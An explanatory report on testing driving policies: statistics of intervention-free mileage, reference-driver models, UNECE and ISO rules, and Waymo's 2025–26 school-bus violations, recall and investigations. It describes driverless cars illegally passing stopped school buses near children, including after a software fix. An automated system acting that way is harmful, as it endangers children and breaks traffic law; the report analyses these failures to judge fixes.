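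Slowing down does not always help. Look tested 16 hand-written planners using UniAD's view of the scene. All of them collided less often per step than UniAD's own planner, but only the two best completed more of the route. When a car steered at the ego vehicle, the best hand-written planner did no better than UniAD. In its worst runs, the hand-written planner was hit because it was slow, while UniAD had already driven past.

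Look also checked whether the best planner's overall gain, from 32.0 to 41.8, came from caution. The planner gained 4.0 points in scenes where it drove much more slowly than UniAD over the first four seconds, and 14.6 points where the speeds were nearly equal. Any developer can make the same comparison. If a safety gain appears only in the slower runs, it may come from caution alone.

### How much clean driving is enough

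If interventions occur independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of none in n kilometres is e^(−λn). The highest rate that a clean drive leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ ≈ 3/n.

The post-trained policy in *World Engine* drove 200 km without an intervention. That result is compatible with a true intervention rate as high as 3/200 = 0.015 per kilometre, or one every 67 km.

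The older policy needed one intervention. If both policies were equally good and drove the same distance, a single intervention would fall on the older one half the time. Five interventions would all fall on the older policy with probability 1 in 32, and five is the smallest number that can pass the usual 5% threshold. But the newer policy usually needs some interventions too. If training halved the intervention rate from one per 200 km to one per 400 km, each policy would have to drive about 7,000 km for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

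To show that it has fewer than one event per million km, a policy needs to drive 3 million km without an event. If one event occurs, the required distance rises to 4.7 million km, and if two occur, to 6.3 million km. The policy must also be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate were one event per million km, it would complete 3 million km without an event only 5% of the time. At one event per 10 million km, it would pass 74% of the time.

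A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 200 km a day, would take 150 days to cover those 3 million km. Human drivers have a fatal crash about once every 160 million km, so the same test for fatal crashes would take the fleet 66 years. Strictly, the count of kilometres also starts again with each new version of the policy.

#### What scenario tests can add

Scenario tests require less driving because they concentrate on the hazard. If a policy gets through 300 independent cut-ins without crashing, we can be 95% confident that it crashes in fewer than 1% of them. Suppose cut-ins this severe occur once every 10,000 km. The policy would then crash in them less than once per million kilometres. Showing the same thing through ordinary driving would take about 3 million km without such a crash. The result applies only to this hazard, and it depends on a realistic simulator, a fair sample of cut-ins and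 a good estimate of how common they are.

Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. With m runs per scenario and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, N runs are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If 20 scenarios each run 100 times and ρ is 0.5, the 2,000 runs are worth about 40. More scenarios would help far more than more repetitions.

When two policies drive the same scenes, only the scenes with different outcomes help compare them. If the new policy fixes 12 crashes and causes 4 new ones, it has 8 fewer crashes, but two equally good policies would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time.

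### Comparison with a reference driver

Some collisions are unavoidable, so a raw collision count can make a policy look worse than it is. Testers can compare the policy with a reference driver, a model of a good human driver, to see which collisions such a driver would have avoided. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo does this. Waymo gathers conflicts started by other road users, using human crash data, its own test driving and expert knowledge. It then simulates its software in these conflicts and compares the collisions and risk of serious injury with those of the reference driver in the same conflicts.

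Waymo calls this model NIEON, for a non-impaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. It is a stricter standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. Deciding when the model should react is difficult. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) ties the response to surprise, which builds up as the scene departs from what the driver expected. A single fixed reaction time cannot represent both a car that stops suddenly, which is surprising at once, and one that drifts slowly towards the lane line, which becomes surprising gradually.

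Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) tested the NIEON model and Waymo's software in simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes, with each replacing the driver who had to respond. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The set was small, so the difference between the two comes from very few crashes. Waymo researchers also designed both the model and the test.

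The fuzzy safety model, a later model from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, represents a driver who starts to brake gently when a gap first becomes uncomfortable. This driver can avoid some crashes that a driver who waits for a clear emergency cannot. A policy that passes when compared with a reference driver who reacts slowly can therefore fail when compared with one who anticipates danger.

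Comparing a policy with real drivers can make the policy look better than it is, depending on which drivers are sampled. In the BADAS-3.0 dashcam test, the original drivers passed 45% of the pairs, not far above the best policy's 39%. But these clips exist because something went wrong, so the drivers in them probably did worse than typical drivers would have. The control that always braked shows that almost all the collisions were still avoidable.

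### What rules and standards ask

UN Regulation No. 157, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), is unusually specific. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds

v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the closing speed. The first term is the time needed if the car brakes at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a delay. In the cut-in from the start, v is 8 m/s, so the limit is 1.02 seconds, or a gap of about 8 metres. The system would have to avoid that collision, because the other car moves in 20 metres ahead. The delay is short because the rule applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

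The regulation also describes a competent and careful human driver as guidance for distinguishing avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. An amended version adds the fuzzy safety model as a second reference.

UNECE has also drawn up a broader regulation for automated driving systems. It combines physical tests, monitoring of cars in use, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe.

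The main standards leave more to the developer, and they are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them. ISO 21448 covers danger from a system that works as designed but is not good enough, such as a policy that sees a car cut in and brakes too late. It requires the developer to show that the risk in known hazardous scenarios is acceptable, and to search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable too. ISO 34502 describes how to build scenario tests around reasonably foreseeable and preventable dangers, again with a competent and careful driver as the reference. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for machine-learned components, including their training data.

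UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists many hazards and common mistakes that the case must address. It does not set a minimum test distance or a passing benchmark score. A developer who relies on simulated cut-ins must therefore justify the choice of scenarios and the simulator's accuracy, and must review the safety case whenever retraining changes the policy.

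## Checking a fix on public roads

A fix can pass every test before release and still fail in traffic, so developers have to keep counting failures afterwards. In 2025, for example, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and some did so again after Waymo had updated the whole fleet. An American school bus signals a stop with flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from its side. Passing the bus while the arm is out is illegal in every state.

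### From the first investigation to the recall query

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 because of an incident described in its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). On 22 September in Atlanta, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus and paused. It then drove around the front of the bus and down the other side, near children getting off. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

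In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, Waymo says that its engineers identified a fault in October and that it installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to recall all 3,067 affected vehicles. The remedy for the recall was the November update, so the recall brought no new software, although news reports often treat the two as separate attempts at a fix.

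Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The school district's lawyers complained to Waymo on 20 November in a letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They counted an average of 1.5 violations a week and said that five came after Waymo assured them on 5 November that the new software was in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix because some cars did not receive it until 17 November.

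The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused and said its recent fixes were sufficient.

In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a car park for four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo brought two cars and collected data on the buses' light patterns. But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. These and one on 1 December brought the total to 24.

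So five violations happened after every car had the fix. Schools were open for roughly five weeks in that period, allowing for holidays, so the rate was about one violation a week, compared with 1.5 before. With so few cases, chance could easily produce that difference.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025. NHTSA keeps the total confidential. In Austin, 19 of the first 24 violations came before that date, so NHTSA must either know of unpublished later incidents or have left out some earlier ones.

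Even if most incidents happened after the fix, that does not prove the fix had no effect, because the later period is much longer. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 25 in the ten months after it, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen by three-quarters.

*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Waymo's response that it had received no citations since March 2026. If true, this is strong evidence of improvement. Schools were open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and early November, so at the earlier rate of one violation a week, Austin alone would have issued about 20 citations. This assumes that the district enforced the law as before and that Waymo's cars still met as many buses. Bot Mutiny could not check Waymo's statement, and violations near buses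 without cameras rarely lead to citations.

The two claims are compatible. The November fix may have been incomplete, and a later change may have worked.

### Why the cars passed the buses

In its recall report, Waymo attributes the violations to the decision to drive on. The cars are designed not to obstruct school buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. After that release, the software sometimes determined that a car stopping or waiting for a bus was in the way, and the car drove on. The corrected software prioritizes staying stopped for a bus with active signals over clearing the way. By this account, the cars had detected the bus and its signals. Seyam and colleagues similarly found planners hitting vehicles they had detected.

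This explanation probably does not cover every case. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools have recorded nine violations since May 2025, so the problem seems to have started before the August release. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September or later, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by mid-November.

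The videos also suggest more than one cause. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Koopman notes that in many of them the car never visibly stops or even slows. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes cars that passed the first of a bus's two stop arms and then stopped abruptly beside the bus. That looks more like late recognition of the signals than a decision to move out of the bus's way. Waymo blamed a perception problem for the Atlanta incident. The Autopian quotes its explanation that the car approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible.

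Videos from outside the car cannot always distinguish between these causes. On 19 December a Waymo car slowed but did not stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin despite company saying* (2026). This resembles the first event in the recall report, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on. Only Waymo's internal records could show whether the original fault survived the fix or the car failed to recognise the signals.

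In one case, a human remote assistant made the mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and recommends safety measures, opened its own investigation in January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on the opposite side of the road. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers passed the same bus.

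The November fix may have worked as intended here, since the car waited until it received the wrong answer. But the violation still happened, so a test of the fix has to include the assistants. If cars requested help at 1,000 buses a week and the assistants were wrong once in 1,000 answers, there would be one violation a week even with faultless software. A developer should also test what the car does when an assistant's answer contradicts the car's camera images.

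The public record does not show how Waymo made the November correction or whether it involved retraining. The recall report describes only what the new software does. Engineers could have retrained a network or changed a hand-written priority rule. The nearest hint is a statement reported by Land Line, in which Waymo's chief safety officer told US senators that the company was working with the Austin district to "incorporate new data into our system". Such data could serve for training, testing or both. So although the case is good evidence of how hard it is to verify a fix, it cannot show whether training on a hazard works.

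### Violations per encounter

To judge the fix, an investigator needs to divide the number of violations by the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus with its signals on. Weekly violation counts are a poor substitute because they also rise when the fleet grows and fall when schools close.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo in December for most of the necessary data. NHTSA wanted to know how often each car had met a stopped school bus, which software version it was running in each incident, whether its approach to buses varied by location, and what role remote assistants played.

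An overall rate can still hide a failure. In this invented example, one pattern of bus lights is common and another is rare.

| Bus lights | Violations before the fix | Rate before | Violations after the fix | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pattern | 8 in 4,000 encounters | 0.20% | 2 in 9,000 encounters | 0.02% |
| Rare pattern | 12 in 1,000 encounters | 1.20% | 12 in 1,000 encounters | 1.20% |
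| All buses | 20 in 5,000 encounters | 0.40% | 14 in 10,000 encounters | 0.14% |

The overall rate falls by about two-thirds, but the fix has not improved how the cars respond to buses with the rare pattern. Expanding into cities with simpler roads or more familiar buses can also improve the average, even if the cars drive no better in Austin. Investigators should therefore compare the same city and the same light pattern before and after the fix, and separately count violations that follow a remote assistant's answer.

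Cities also differ in the share of violations they detect. All 519 of Austin's buses have cameras, so a city without bus cameras could report fewer violations even if Waymo's cars drove worse there. Waymo could avoid this problem by searching its own cars' recordings for every encounter with a bus.

If the violation rate before the fix was 0.4%, then by the 3/n rule, 7,500 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen by at least 90%. Waymo's fleet could probably collect that many encounters in a few weeks of the school term, though collecting enough with a rare light pattern would take longer.

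### The company's figures and the district's

Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters every week and do better around buses than human drivers, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in*. The company also stresses that none of the violations led to a collision. But "thousands" is a national figure, so dividing Austin's violations by it would make the city's violation rate look far too low. Waymo's statement also does not define an encounter. Waymo's other main figure, 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks, covers driving in general and provides little evidence of how its cars behave around school buses.

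The district had issued more than 7,000 citations to all drivers by January, so Waymo's 24 were a tiny share. Its police argue that Waymo's cars, unlike human drivers, do not learn from a citation. They say about 98% of the drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second one.

A repeat rate of 2% is not evidence that citations change drivers' behaviour, although they may. Koopman estimates that only about 1% of Austin's human drivers were caught passing a bus. If citations went to a random 1% of drivers and had no effect on their behaviour, about 99% of those cited would still avoid a second one in the same period.

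Koopman also compares violations per car. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, so 24 violations correspond to 12% of its fleet, compared with about 1% for human drivers. However, NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 cars imply that each robotaxi drives about 1,000 miles a week, roughly four times as far as a typical private car. Adjusting for distance reduces the 12% to about 3%. Waymo's cars still look worse than human drivers, but the estimate is rough, and the two groups may not meet buses equally often per mile.

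### One policy in thousands of cars

The district treats Waymo as a single driver, which is unfair when comparing numbers of violations but reasonable when asking whether the driver learns. Human drivers also make mistakes around buses, but they don't all develop the same new fault in the same month. Waymo's cars all run essentially the same software, so if a light pattern or an approach angle misleads one of them, it will probably mislead others in the same situation. Not every car will fail, because their positions and the traffic around them differ slightly.

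A human driver may learn from a citation immediately, but a Waymo car won't drive differently after one until engineers find the cause and release new software. Between the broad release of the faulty version in mid-September and the start of the fix on 5 November, the fleet drove about 14 million miles, more than a typical American driver would cover in a thousand years.

Because the cars share a policy, a correction can reach all of them within days. The November update took 12 days. But a new fault can spread just as fast, and the August release apparently made the cars worse at something they had usually done correctly. Koopman points out that Waymo drove most of its 100 million miles on other software versions, so those miles are weak evidence about the current one.

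The quickest protection against a shared error is to keep the whole fleet away from the hazard. After its cars repeatedly entered freeway construction zones, Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country in November 2026 while it worked on a remedy, and California barred the cars from its freeways, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

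Doing the same for school buses would have meant keeping the cars off the road for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, as the Austin district wanted. Koopman suggests narrower measures. Waymo could avoid scheduled bus stops at the scheduled times, or its cars could treat every stopped school bus as if children were getting on or off, whatever its lights show. Under the second rule, the car on 12 January would not have needed to send a query about the signals.
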